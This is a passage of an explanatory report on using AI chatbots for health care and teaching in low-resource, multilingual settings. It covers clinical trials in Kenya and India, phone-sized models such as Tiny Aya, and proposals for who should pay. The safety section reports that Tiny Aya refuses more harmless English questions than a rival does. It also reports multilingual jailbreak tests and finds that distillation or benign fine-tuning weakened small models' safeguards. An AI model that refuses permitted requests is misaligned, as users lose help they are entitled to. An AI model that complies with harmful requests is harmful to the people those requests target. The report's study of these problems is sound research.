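The study also gives reason to doubt that health workers will filter out a model's mistakes. Those in the study followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, even though their trainers had warned them that the advice might be wrong.

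Models newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but the notes would still lack the same information. When the researchers gave their model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

### ASHABot and the nurses behind it

India has nearly a million ASHAs, women who get three or four weeks of initial training and each look after the health of about 1,000 people. They take their questions to nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and each supervise several villages. *ASHABot* describes a trial of the WhatsApp chatbot with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, run with the Indian charity Khushi Baby.

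An ASHA can type a question in Hindi, record it or tap one the chatbot suggests. The system searches government handbooks and other documents for relevant passages, and GPT-4 writes an answer from what it finds. Two doctors who checked samples of these answers rated their accuracy at 94 and 85 per cent. In an earlier pilot, testers marked nine of 374 replies as inaccurate, and three of those errors came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents.

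If the search finds no answer, the chatbot replies "I don't know" and sends the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three have given relevant replies, GPT-4 combines them into one answer, using the majority view if they disagree. Doctors can then add the new information to the collection so the chatbot can answer the question next time.

This arrangement mostly failed. Over 107 days, ASHABot could not answer 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. The nurse-midwives supplied enough replies to settle only 19 of them, and ASHAs waited an average of 59 hours for the result. By then they had usually found the answer elsewhere. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* describes such answers as arriving "within hours", which the trial's records do not support.

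The nurse-midwives were already overworked, and nobody paid them for the extra work. Each received an average of 461 requests, more than four a day, and agreed to look at about a fifth of them. Some feared being judged for a wrong answer or for admitting they didn't know. Many of the questions were also hard to answer safely. One question was about the dose of a medicine but left out whether it was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave the nurse-midwife no way to ask.

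Khushi Baby hopes to offer the chatbot to every ASHA in India. If they all used it as the trial group did, it would leave about 120,000 questions a day unanswered, each needing replies from at least three nurse-midwives. More documents would reduce that number, but a larger group would also ask about more topics. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) describes the general problem as fitting AI into the routines of workers who are already stretched.

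The ASHAs came to trust the chatbot. They first tested it with questions they could answer themselves, and checked it less as they found it reliable. When it disagreed with a nurse-midwife, they tended to believe the chatbot, partly because it carried the name of the state health ministry. That trust could do harm when the chatbot was wrong. But the nurse-midwives also made mistakes, and one confirmed an ASHA's mistaken belief about when to take iron tablets after the chatbot had given the correct advice.

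Several ASHAs valued being able to ask questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a supervisor. One had accidentally given two babies each other's vaccines. The chatbot told her that she could give the missed doses the following month, and she stopped worrying. But when a health worker takes a mistake like this to a private chatbot, a nurse or doctor who might want to examine the babies may never hear about it. The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

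### What a mother asking alone would lack

These studies all put trained people between the model and the patient. They say much less about the woman in northern Nigeria who asks a public chatbot about her feverish child:

| | Rwandan evaluation | Penda trial | ASHABot | A mother using a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the patient | A health worker trained to include the important details | A clinical officer who has examined the patient | A health worker | The mother |
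| Connection | Researchers ran the models themselves | The clinic already kept its records online | Khushi Baby paid for mobile data | Whatever she can afford |
| Local guidelines | The same instructions for every model | Kenyan guidelines in every request | Indian government handbooks | Whatever the model learned in training |
| Who can catch an error | Senior doctors, after the test | The clinical officer | The ASHA, or a nurse or doctor she consults | The mother or someone she knows |

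When a mother consults a chatbot about a sick child instead of seeing a clinician, the biggest loss may be the examination. A clinical officer can take the child's temperature, count the breaths and order a malaria test, and AI Consult gives a red warning if the vital signs are missing. The mother may know only that the child feels hot and isn't drinking. A chatbot can prompt her to count the child's breaths for a minute, but it can't check her count. If it recommends a medicine, she still has to find and pay for it.

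Some services give patients part of this support without a clinician present. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes PROMPTS, which answers text messages from women who attend public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties. It receives 15,000 questions a day, and its software flags women who may need immediate care. A service like this has a record of which clinics its users attend. When a public chatbot advises a mother to go to a clinic, nobody will notice if she doesn't go.

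A mother alone at night may also have more to gain than Penda's patients did, because she may have no other medical advice. Penda's patients were already seeing a trained clinician at a network with regular audits and feedback, so the tool could add only a second opinion. The clinical trials can't show whether this larger possible gain outweighs the greater danger of an uncorrected mistake.

### Whether existing care is the right standard

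Someone who is ill today needs a tool that leaves her better off than she would be without it. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Requiring a model to be free of mistakes before anyone could use it would hold it to a standard that existing clinicians do not meet.

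Critics can object that an overstretched service is too low a standard for judging a chatbot. A government might take the chatbot's higher score as a reason to leave clinics short of staff, and patients in poor countries would then get care that rich countries would not accept. Comparing the model only with the present service also leaves out other ways to improve care. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic improved both the quality of care and patients' health. At Penda, an earlier system of simple, non-AI reminders, together with other work to improve quality, raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year.

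How much this objection matters depends on what the tool would displace. GPT-4o cost Penda about four cents per patient, or $400 a year for a clinic with 10,000 visits, which is not enough to hire a doctor. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. Integration, training and maintenance cost extra, but a clinic could probably afford such a tool and still press for more staff. The objection is much stronger against a plan to replace nurses with a chatbot or to take up their time without paying them.

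So far, though, the models have clearly outperformed existing care only in evaluations done on paper. The doctors who met the patients in Kano saw little improvement, and the Kenyan trial could not establish that patients' health improved. Existing care is therefore harder to beat than critics suggest when researchers measure what happens to patients rather than how good the answers look.

Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, which would be expensive. Penda's care was already relatively good, which may also have left less room for improvement than there is elsewhere. PATH, which sponsored the trial, lists its further studies in *Large language models for health equity*, including one of a telephone hotline that lets rural health workers in Nigeria consult a model by voice. Many of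 those workers have no doctor nearby, so good advice could make more difference to their patients than it did in Nairobi.

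## Models that run on a phone without a connection

An on-device model is small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and it needs no connection once installed. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that covers 70 languages. It takes up 2.14 gigabytes and writes about ten tokens a second on an iPhone 13, released in 2021. In several African languages it gives much better answers than other models of its size. But it gets only 45 per cent of Global-MMLU questions right, compared with 94 per cent for a frontier model. Many people without a reliable signal also own phones that can't run it.

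### What fits in a phone's memory

A model consists mostly of its parameters, and the phone has to hold them in memory while the model writes:

memory for the parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually release models with two bytes per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB. At half a byte (four bits) each, it needs 3.5 GB. Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters, so it needs 6.7 GB at two bytes each and about 1.7 GB at half a byte. The four-bit version that Salamanca and colleagues recommend takes 2.14 GB because it keeps some parameters at higher precision.

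The phone also needs working memory for the conversation, since the model stores a set of numbers for every token it reads or writes. Tiny Aya's published design implies about 74 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens would add less than 0.1 GB. The longest input the model accepts, 8,192 tokens, would add roughly 0.4 GB.

Phones typically have 6 to 12 GB of memory, according to Miranda and colleagues, but the operating system and other apps need part of it. When Salamanca and colleagues tried to run Tiny Aya without compression, even recent iPhones ran out of memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter might fit on a phone with 8 GB, but not on one with 4 GB.

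The typical phone in that range is also better than the 3G smartphones and feature phones that many Africans use. A feature phone can't run any of these models, and a smartphone with 2 GB of memory has too little for Tiny Aya.

Users also have to get the model onto the phone. At the $1.01 per gigabyte in the Sierra Leonean teacher study, downloading Tiny Aya would cost about $2.16 and use almost two-thirds of the data that an average subscription in a low-income country uses in a month. The same amount of data would carry about 600,000 WhatsApp chatbot replies, at 3.5 kilobytes each. An offline model therefore helps people cope without a signal, but it won't save them mobile data unless they can download it over a clinic's Wi-Fi or copy it from a memory card.

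### Speed and battery

To write each token, the phone has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. The speed of the memory therefore sets a rough upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes the phone can read per second ÷ size of the model in gigabytes

Miranda and colleagues report that mobile graphics chips read memory at 26 to 63 GB per second. At those speeds, the 2.14 GB version of Tiny Aya could generate at most 12 to 29 tokens per second, and the uncompressed version only 4 to 9. Salamanca and colleagues measured about 10 tokens per second on the iPhone 13 and 32 on the iPhone 17 Pro, whose memory is probably faster than 63 GB per second. Cheap Android phones may well be slower than either iPhone.

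The average chatbot reply to the Sierra Leonean teachers had 156 words, or about 190 tokens in English. The older iPhone would take about 19 seconds to generate it, and the newer one about 6. In a language that needs twice as many tokens, the older phone would take about 38 seconds. The organisation behind a chatbot usually pays for extra tokens when the model runs in a data centre, but on a phone they take up the user's time and drain the battery.

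The phone must also process the question before it can start to answer, and the iPhone 13 was slow at this too. The speed test used only 100 tokens of input, so an app that adds several pages of medical guidelines to each question would keep its user waiting much longer.

Salamanca and colleagues did not report battery use. In their survey, Miranda and colleagues cite measurements of several joules per token for compressed models on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. At 5 joules per token, a 190-token reply would use just under 2 per cent of a charge, though a phone's chip may well be more efficient than a Raspberry Pi. Miranda and colleagues also state that text generation can use 0.042 kilowatt-hours, or 9 per cent of a smartphone charge. The two figures can't both be right, because 0.042 kilowatt-hours is nearly three full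 charges.

### Many languages in a small model

Models generally get better at handling many languages as they get larger, which conflicts with the limits of a phone. Google's Gemma 3 models show how unevenly a reduction in size can affect languages. Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, scored their translations from English with a program that estimates how bad the errors are, so a lower score is better:

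| Error score by model size | 27 billion parameters | 12 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.63 | 1.93 | 2.72 |
| Bengali | 2.56 | 2.87 | 3.86 |
| Latvian | 7.55 | 9.90 | 15.75 |

Going from the largest model to the smallest adds about 1 point in German, only slightly more in Bengali, and 8 in Latvian. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, while Latvian has fewer than 2 million.

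Training a model for one task can partly make up for its smaller size. TranslateGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra training in translation, did better at 12 billion parameters than ordinary Gemma 3 at 27 billion in all three languages. But the 4-billion version still scored 12.12 in Latvian, and a 12-billion model needs at least 6 GB even at half a byte per parameter.

Few researchers work on limited hardware and language coverage together. Of the 232 papers that Miranda and colleagues surveyed, 29 reported results for a single language, and 25 of those dealt only with running models on limited hardware. None of the papers that dealt only with hardware covered more than ten languages. The survey includes 36 papers about deployed systems, but not all of these systems work offline. ASHABot, for example, relies on GPT-4 in a data centre.

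### What compression does to weaker languages

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, explain the simplest method. It replaces each parameter with a whole number of equal steps. With *N* bits per parameter, the size of a step is:

step = largest parameter, ignoring its sign ÷ (2^(*N*−1) − 1)

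With four bits, the divisor is 7. If the largest parameter is 0.70, each step is 0.10, so a parameter of 0.33 becomes 0.30 and one of 0.04 becomes zero. If the largest is 1.40, each step is 0.20 and 0.33 becomes 0.40. One large parameter therefore makes the rounding coarser for all the others. To limit this effect, developers usually divide the parameters into groups, often of 128, and give each group its own step size.

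Rounding a model's parameters may do more harm in languages with little training text, because what the model learned from that text may depend on small adjustments that rounding can erase. Marchisio and colleagues cite earlier research in which compression most hurt a model's handling of rare features.

Their own measurements partly support this. At eight bits, four models of 8 to 103 billion parameters lost almost nothing outside English. At four bits, the average loss across automatic tests was 0.9 per cent for the largest model and 3.7 per cent for the smallest. Losses were greater on harder tasks, with a 35-billion-parameter model losing 13.1 per cent of its score in mathematics. Languages in non-Latin scripts lost more than those in Latin script, at 1.9 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent in the largest model and 3.7 per cent compared with 3.0 per cent in the smallest. The study covered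 23 languages, but none from Sub-Saharan Africa and only Hindi from South Asia.

Human raters reported much larger losses than automatic tests showed. For the largest model at four bits, the tests showed a loss of 0.3 per cent in French and 1.7 per cent in Japanese, while the raters reported drops of 16.6 and 16.0 per cent. The raters chose between pairs of answers, and a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, so these figures don't mean that one answer in six became wrong. The similar drops they reported in French and Japanese weaken the case that compression mainly hurts languages in non-Latin scripts.

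Tiny Aya lost little quality in a similar comparison. Another model rated its answers to open questions, and the average score fell by 1.4 points out of 100 for the recommended four-bit version, 2.1 for a simpler four-bit version and almost nothing at eight bits. Scores tended to fall more in languages with less text on the web, although the loss levelled off in those with the least. Since automatic tests missed so much in the earlier study, native speakers might notice a greater loss than these ratings show.

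Better quantization methods use calibration text, a small sample that developers run through the model to find which parameters matter most. Marchisio and colleagues used 128 English samples for some of their models. A parameter that matters only in Igbo may look unimportant when the calibration text is in English, so developers might preserve the model's Igbo better by including some Igbo text.

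The evidence that non-English calibration text helps is mixed. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 predicted text in ten languages best after calibration on several languages. GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of calibration language than AWQ, another common method. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no significant benefit from non-English calibration text in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The two studies used different methods and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. The 8-billion-parameter model is closer in size to what a phone could run.

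Developers can also shrink a model by pruning it, or removing the parameters that seem to contribute least. Pruning carries the same risk if developers judge the parameters on English text alone. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model can also learn the larger one's mistakes in a language. To reduce this problem, Salamanca and colleagues collected answers from three larger models and had one of those models combine the best parts into a single answer for Tiny Aya to learn from.

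### Tiny Aya in nine languages

Cohere tried to spread Tiny Aya's limited capacity evenly across languages. Each of the model's ten African languages made up about 1 per cent of the data used to train it to follow instructions, compared with 1.8 per cent for French and 13.8 per cent for English. Cohere also gave it a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which reduces the number of tokens needed for text in scripts such as Amharic's. The vocabulary takes up about half a billion parameters, or 16 per cent of the model.

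The table compares Tiny Aya with two models of about 4 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The scores for open questions are another model's ratings out of 100 for accuracy, fluency, coherence and following instructions. The mathematics scores are the percentage of school-level problems each model solved:

| | Open questions: Tiny Aya | Open questions: Gemma 3 | Open questions: Qwen3.5 | Mathematics: Tiny Aya | Mathematics: Gemma 3 |
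|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.0 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 72 | 92 |
| Hindi | 91.5 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 58 | 64 |
| Bengali | 88.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 53 | 59 |
| Swahili | 87.1 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 59 | 56 |
| Hausa | 83.2 | 28.1 | 56.4 | 48 | 16 |
| Amharic | 77.8 | 43.6 | 63.7 | 36 | 36 |
| Zulu | 75.3 | 21.4 | 40.2 | 37 | 5 |
| Yoruba | 69.6 | 25.6 | 48.6 | 42 | 6 |
| Wolof | 62.6 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 19 | 2 |

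Tiny Aya is far ahead in most of the African languages but behind in English, Hindi and Bengali. A Hausa speaker would gain a lot by choosing it, while a Hindi speaker would probably do better with one of the others.

The ratings for open questions may overstate Tiny Aya's ability. Cohere translated the questions with the same two systems it had used to make the model's training data, so their style would have resembled that data. The mathematics problems are a better test because native speakers had checked the translations. Tiny Aya solved an average of 39 per cent of them across eight African languages, compared with 18 per cent for Gemma 3 and 21 per cent for Qwen3.5.

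All of these models know much less than a frontier model. If Tiny Aya guesses at random whenever it doesn't know an answer, its 45 per cent on Global-MMLU means it knows about 27 per cent of the answers. Its local knowledge is weaker still. On BLEnD, the test of everyday life, it correctly answered 64 per cent of questions about the United States, but only 11 per cent of those about northern Nigeria when asked in Hausa and 24 per cent when asked in English.

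Tiny Aya's advantage doesn't extend to every low-resource language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), an independent study, concludes that the model does better in languages with the most text and underperforms in those with little or a moderate amount. The studies' results probably differ partly because they tested different languages. The independent study includes languages outside the model's 70, such as Belarusian, where Tiny Aya scored 73.2 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent in Amharic, which it was trained on.

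### Reasoning versions and newer Gemma models

Later versions of Tiny Aya reason before they answer. *Building Multilingual Bridges*, published in September 2026, compares two of them with Qwen3.5. In Amharic, the version that reasons mainly in English scored 74.0 per cent, above Qwen3.5's 70.0, while the version that reasons in the user's language scored 63.6. In Bengali, they scored 84.0 and 79.0 per cent respectively, both above Qwen3.5's 75.0. Other teams have adapted the model too. Cohere (2026) describes one project, Tiny Aya Math Edition, that trains it to show its work when it solves mathematics problems.

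Reasoning is slow on a phone. At ten tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would delay the answer by 100 seconds. The version that reasons in English also has a non-commercial licence, according to Cohere Labs' *tiny aya en thinker*, so a start-up couldn't simply build a paid Hausa assistant on it.

Google has also released newer models for phones and laptops. Gemma 3n covers about 140 languages, and the Gemma 4 family includes E4B. The "E" stands for "effective", because only some of the model's parameters need to be in the device's fastest memory at once. Gemma 4's tokenizer is also relatively efficient for Amharic, which helps with speed and battery use.

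Cohere's published comparison used Gemma 3, so it doesn't show whether Tiny Aya is still ahead of Google's models in Hausa or Zulu. An organisation choosing between them should test compressed versions of both with questions its users have asked, and on the phones those users own, because a model that gives slightly better answers on a laptop may not fit on a phone.

### A child-health assistant with fixed rules

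A model that solves fewer than half of school mathematics problems in Hausa should not calculate a child's dose of medicine. PediBot, a free child-health assistant, uses ordinary software to calculate doses. It answers in several languages, including English, Hindi and Arabic, and also gives emergency warnings in Swahili. ICTworks' *Offline, Local and Cited* (2026) is an account of the project by its creator, an architect in Spain.

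PediBot uses a language model to answer parents' questions, but the model may use only passages that a search finds in medical guidelines. The answer cites a source for each part, and PediBot tells the parent if the guidelines don't cover the question. Fixed rules identify the warning signs that mean a child needs urgent care. The dose calculator uses the child's weight and a published table.

The calculator also has to account for which medicine the parent has. Paracetamol drops in Ethiopia are much weaker than those in Spain. If they were a quarter as strong, for example, a parent who measured the Spanish volume would give a quarter of the intended dose. PediBot therefore lists the bottles sold in each country and lets parents type in the information from their own label.

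PediBot's creator says that its most important parts keep working without a connection after the first visit. The evidence that PediBot works well also comes from its creator. Rules and dose tables need hardly any memory, so they can run on phones with too little memory for a language model. For the mother of a feverish child, a reliable list of danger signs may be more useful than a fluent answer from a weak model, though the list can't help her with a question nobody anticipated.

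### Safeguards and corrections without a server

An offline model can't lose its connection halfway through an answer, and its users' questions don't have to leave the phone. If people in Rwanda had used an offline app, GiveDirectly's staff could not have read their private questions, although anyone who borrowed their phones might still have seen the conversations.

The same privacy makes failures harder to find. ASHABot's records showed which questions it had failed to answer, so doctors could add the missing information. An offline app's developer gets no such record unless the app saves conversations and uploads them when the phone reconnects, which reduces that privacy.

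Corrections also reach offline models late. If a health ministry withdraws a medicine, developers can update a chatbot that runs in a data centre the same day. A model on a phone that is rarely online may keep giving the old advice for months, and replacing Tiny Aya means downloading another 2 GB. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping medical facts in a separate document that the model consults. The plain text of a 100-page guideline is less than a megabyte, so even a weak connection could deliver a new edition.

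A classifier that screened questions and replies on the phone would need extra memory, and the user could remove it. The safety of an offline model therefore depends more on the model's safety training, which often transfers poorly from English to low-resource languages.

Tiny Aya did well on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. It responded safely to 91 per cent of them on average and to 94 per cent in Swahili, the only African language in the test. Gemma 3 responded safely to 80 per cent in Swahili and Qwen3.5 to 54 per cent. The older Qwen3 responded safely to only 2 per cent, mostly because 91 per cent of its replies were meaningless or irrelevant, while 7 per cent were unsafe.

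The judge in this test was another Cohere model, Command A, which had also helped to write Tiny Aya's training answers. It may have been biased towards replies that resembled its own. Tiny Aya also refused more harmless questions in English, 10.4 per cent compared with 3.6 per cent for Gemma 3. A version of Tiny Aya specialised for languages of Africa and West Asia translates into African languages slightly better, but averaged lower on MultiJail, at 88 per cent.

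A safety score can count confused replies as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a test of Tiny Aya on harmful prompts that mixed languages. The model refused 66 per cent of the requests and gave confused replies to about 30 per cent, so a simple safe-or-unsafe score would have rated it 96 per cent safe. A confused reply may do no harm when someone asks how to commit a crime, but a person who describes thoughts of suicide in mixed Hindi and English needs a clear answer.

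Further training can weaken a small model's safeguards even when the developer means well. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to teach three small models to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does, using about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages. Afterwards, all three complied with more of the harmful requests in the MultiJail benchmark, with increases of up to 16.6 percentage points. Training on harmless text can have a similar effect. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in nine languages with small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*.

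Quantization, which compresses a model, also changes it. Salamanca and colleagues measured its effect on the quality of Tiny Aya's answers, but they published no safety results for the compressed versions, which are the ones a phone would run. A developer who compresses the model for Hausa speakers should repeat the safety tests in Hausa on the compressed version before anyone installs it. Once it is installed, a mistake would be hard to notice and slow to correct.

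## Proposals for who should bear the cost

Developers have good reason to pay for problems they could fix cheaply, such as a tokenizer that breaks Amharic into fragments, but less reason to pay for weak mobile signals or a language's lack of written text. Researchers and officials have proposed stricter rules for government purchasing, safety tests in more languages, fairer prices, public funding and locally controlled models. Little of this is law in Africa. By mid-2026 neither Kenya nor Nigeria had a statute specific to AI, and the duties in their draft laws were too general to require a test in Swahili or Hausa.

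### The fairness argument, premise by premise

Most of these proposals rest on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers choose the defaults, such as which languages a model learns well and what kind of connection it needs.
2. Those defaults put measurable costs on some users.
3. Those users are among the people least able to afford them.
4. Developers, or the organisations that deploy their models, should therefore bear more of the cost.

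The conclusion also needs a principle of responsibility as a premise. A plausible one is that whoever makes a choice for other people should pay for the harm it does them if the harm was avoidable at reasonable cost.

Developers choose many of the defaults, including tokenizer vocabularies, which is why Santali needs far more tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer than with Sarvam's. But they did not create the shortage of text in low-resource languages, which Peppin and colleagues attribute partly to weak economic incentives, little institutional support and political oppression. Lucas and colleagues point to colonial powers that criminalised Indigenous languages. Deployers make choices too. For example, the company behind theTeacher.AI put it on WhatsApp, which spared teachers the cost of loading web pages.

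The costs differ in how easily they can be measured and in who bears them. Token counts are easy to measure. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, puts the cost of using AI in low-resource languages at up to five times the cost in English. The organisation behind a chatbot usually pays this. Users spend time and mobile data, but the survey of Kenyans and Nigerians counted types of problem and did not measure the time or data used.

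The third premise is more accurate for countries than for individuals. A basic data plan takes a much larger share of income in the poorest countries, yet 27 per cent of respondents in that survey used a paid version of an AI tool. A profitable Ethiopian bank also pays the same token premium as a charity. Help based only on language would therefore subsidise some customers who don't need it.

These qualifications support the narrower conclusion that developers should pay for costs they could have avoided cheaply, deployers should make sure the service suits its users, and public money should cover shortages that no AI company caused.

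### Objections from choice, existing services, delay and revenue

Users can bear more than their fair share of a chatbot's cost even though, as Oyemike and colleagues accept, nobody has to use one and people who do usually gain from it. A user who can't recognise a wrong answer has not knowingly accepted the risk. People also lose much of their choice when a public body adopts a tool. A pupil, for example, does not decide whether her school teaches mathematics with a chatbot.

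Defenders of current models can also argue that a model should be compared with the care or teaching people have now, not with what an English speaker gets from the same model. This matters because the clinical studies show that existing care often contains serious mistakes. The comparison is the right one for deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all, but it doesn't settle who should pay to improve it. If a developer could halve the wrong answers in Igbo at little expense, a shortage of Igbo-speaking doctors would make the improvement more urgent.

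New requirements could delay useful services. If models had to pass a full set of safety tests in every language before release, Twi speakers might wait years for one that could already help them. Song and colleagues suggest testing in stages, first whether a model can read a language's script and understand the language, then whether it follows instructions, reasons in context and recognises uncertainty. A regulator could allow general release at an early stage if the developer published the results, and require more testing before a hospital used the model.

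The financial objection is harder to answer because, as Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge, features for people with slow connections mainly serve markets where each user brings in little revenue. Lucas and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in less-used languages unless safety in them becomes a core requirement. OpenAI's tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o fits this account. It greatly reduced the token premium for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but not for Santali.

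Low revenue is a poor reason for a company to leave cheap repairs undone, but it is a serious problem for expensive ones, because a company that has to serve Malawi at a loss may stop serving it. Public funding would reduce that risk, as would common rules across many countries, since a company would give up far more by leaving all of them than by leaving one.

### User-burden reports when governments buy AI

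Oyemike and colleagues want governments that buy AI for schools or clinics to make vendors report the burden on the people who will use it. The reports would cover how often and for how long users check answers, how well the system handles local accents and dialects, how well it works on a weak connection, and how much data common tasks use. Vendors with low-data or offline versions would then have an advantage in competing for contracts. The researchers suggest public agencies try these measures in small pilots first.

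Data use would be the simplest to check. A ministry could run ten typical tasks on a cheap phone and record the megabytes used. Vendors could improve their results by showing users how much data a question is likely to use before they send it, or by holding the question until the signal returns.

Verification time is much harder to interpret. People may spend little time checking because the answers are reliable, because they trust wrong answers or because they can't afford the data needed to check. Suppose users spend one minute checking each answer from chatbot A and three minutes on each from chatbot B, but catch 20 per cent of A's errors and 80 per cent of B's. A would look better on time alone. A useful test would therefore give typical users some answers the tester knows are wrong, and record both how long they spend checking and how many errors they catch.

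Vendors also benefit from reporting good results, so an independent organisation should run the tests. Charging bidders for them might drive out a Nigerian start-up but hardly affect a large American company, so the government could pay instead. Even then, the reports would cover only services that governments buy. A mother who asks a free public chatbot about her child's fever would benefit only if the vendor made the same improvements there.

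### Safety results for each language

In their position paper, Lucas and colleagues argue that technical fixes will fail unless the affected communities help decide what counts as harm. They want safety material in the main training text, universal standards for harms such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making weapons, and local standards, set by communities, for harms such as caste-based slurs.

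For each language, developers would then publish how often attempts to get harmful content succeed and how often the model refuses requests that the community considers legitimate. Fluent speakers would check the results. The paper proposes testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six levels of digital resources. It also proposes that regulators require reporting by language for widely used systems.

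A sample of 25 languages could reveal a general weakness, but if it left out Twi, a Ghanaian clinic would still have to run its own test of whether a chatbot is safe in Twi. Lucas and colleagues also want developers to publish the safety gap between English and each of the other languages. That figure could mislead on its own, because a developer could shrink the gap by making the model less safe in English.

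Under community standards, a government or a dominant group could also claim to speak for a whole language community and classify a minority's complaints as hate speech. Counting wrongful refusals offers some protection, but only if the minority helps decide which requests are legitimate.

A cheaper approach is to translate each message into English and run an English safety filter on it. Lucas and colleagues accept that this catches obvious violations, but object that translation loses cultural context and gives attackers another weakness to exploit. They also say the extra delay and cost fall hardest on people with poor connections. This last objection is weaker, because the translation can run in the data centre without using the user's mobile data. Such a filter could be a reasonable stopgap where no better one exists.

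The paper's main technical claim is that safety training added after a model's main training can't make up for a shortage of text, but its own experiment gives this mixed support. Twenty safety classifiers averaged 67.1 per cent accuracy on 50 dialects of English, compared with 82.8 per cent on standard American English. Further training on dialect examples cut the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, but for six dialect communities the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 percentage points more often. Lucas and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but the larger result is that targeted training removed most of the problem. Hausa shares far less text with standard English than any English dialect does, so the same training might work much less well there.

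### Charging for meaning instead of tokens

Providers could charge the same amount for the same content in any language. One way would be to lower the price per token where a language needs more tokens:

price per token = English price per token ÷ token premium for equal meaning

GPT-5 uses about 5.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for the same text in English. If the English price is $10 per million output tokens, the Amharic price would fall to about $1.72 per million, and a chatbot would then cost the same to run in either language.

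The model would still have to generate all the tokens, so other customers or the provider would bear the difference. If 1 per cent of a provider's content was in languages with a premium of 5.8 and the rest was in English, the provider could recover its costs by charging everyone 4.8 per cent more than English customers pay now.

This discount would be awkward to administer. The provider would have to identify the language of every request, including those that mix two, and a premium calculated from translated sentences might not suit medical notes or chat messages. The discount would go to whoever pays the bill, including large companies, and people who use free chatbots would see no change in price. It also wouldn't make replies faster, so it would make most sense as a stopgap until the developer trains a new model with a better vocabulary.

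The former Swiss diplomat Christian Schlaepfer proposes investment instead of pricing changes. In an article for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, he describes the higher token costs as part of a market failure and wants governments to fund better multilingual models.

### Public money for language data and computing

A company that pays for a large collection of Hausa text may earn little from it, and if it releases the text, competitors can use it for free. This is the usual argument for public funding. Peppin and colleagues recommend paying for open test sets, both translated and locally written, for long-term annotation work in endangered languages, and for computing in regions where researchers have little of it.

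Schlaepfer considers large investments in thousands of languages unrealistic. He wants policymakers to set criteria for choosing investments that bring the most benefit to the most people, and to draw on material held by archives and public broadcasters. He also suggests that public contracts could oblige developers to invest in multilingual models.

A funder trying to help the most people would favour Hausa over a language with 5,000 speakers, while a fund for endangered languages might do the opposite. Both aims are reasonable, but they compete for the same money. If the purpose is better health advice, the number of speakers who can't use another language well is a better guide to funding than the total number of speakers.

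Taxpayers in poor countries could also pay for data that rich companies use for profit. UNDP tries to prevent this in its language projects in Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, where local communities decide who owns the data and how to share revenue. Lucas and colleagues suggest letting communities permit research while forbidding commercial use, and cite Māori communities in New Zealand that kept control of their language data. Nigerian lawmakers introduced a Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill in 2025, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*.

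Such limits protect communities from exploitation, but they could also keep a language out of the commercial models that its speakers use most. A licence that charges large companies and lets local groups use the data for free would ease this conflict, provided someone could afford to enforce it.

### Borrowing frontier models while building local ones

A country that relies on foreign models can lose access to them. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) gives the example of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and disabled worldwide three days later to comply with an American export-control order that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's other models kept running, so a clinic that had already tested one of them could have switched to it.

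Vota nevertheless thinks African countries should keep using foreign frontier models. The continent has about 18 per cent of the world's people and less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, and he doubts that it can train its own frontier models this decade. He would spend money on local data, local evaluation and small open models, all of which cost less to own. Organisations can adapt these small models to one task and run them on phones, and nobody abroad can switch off a model once a health worker has downloaded it.

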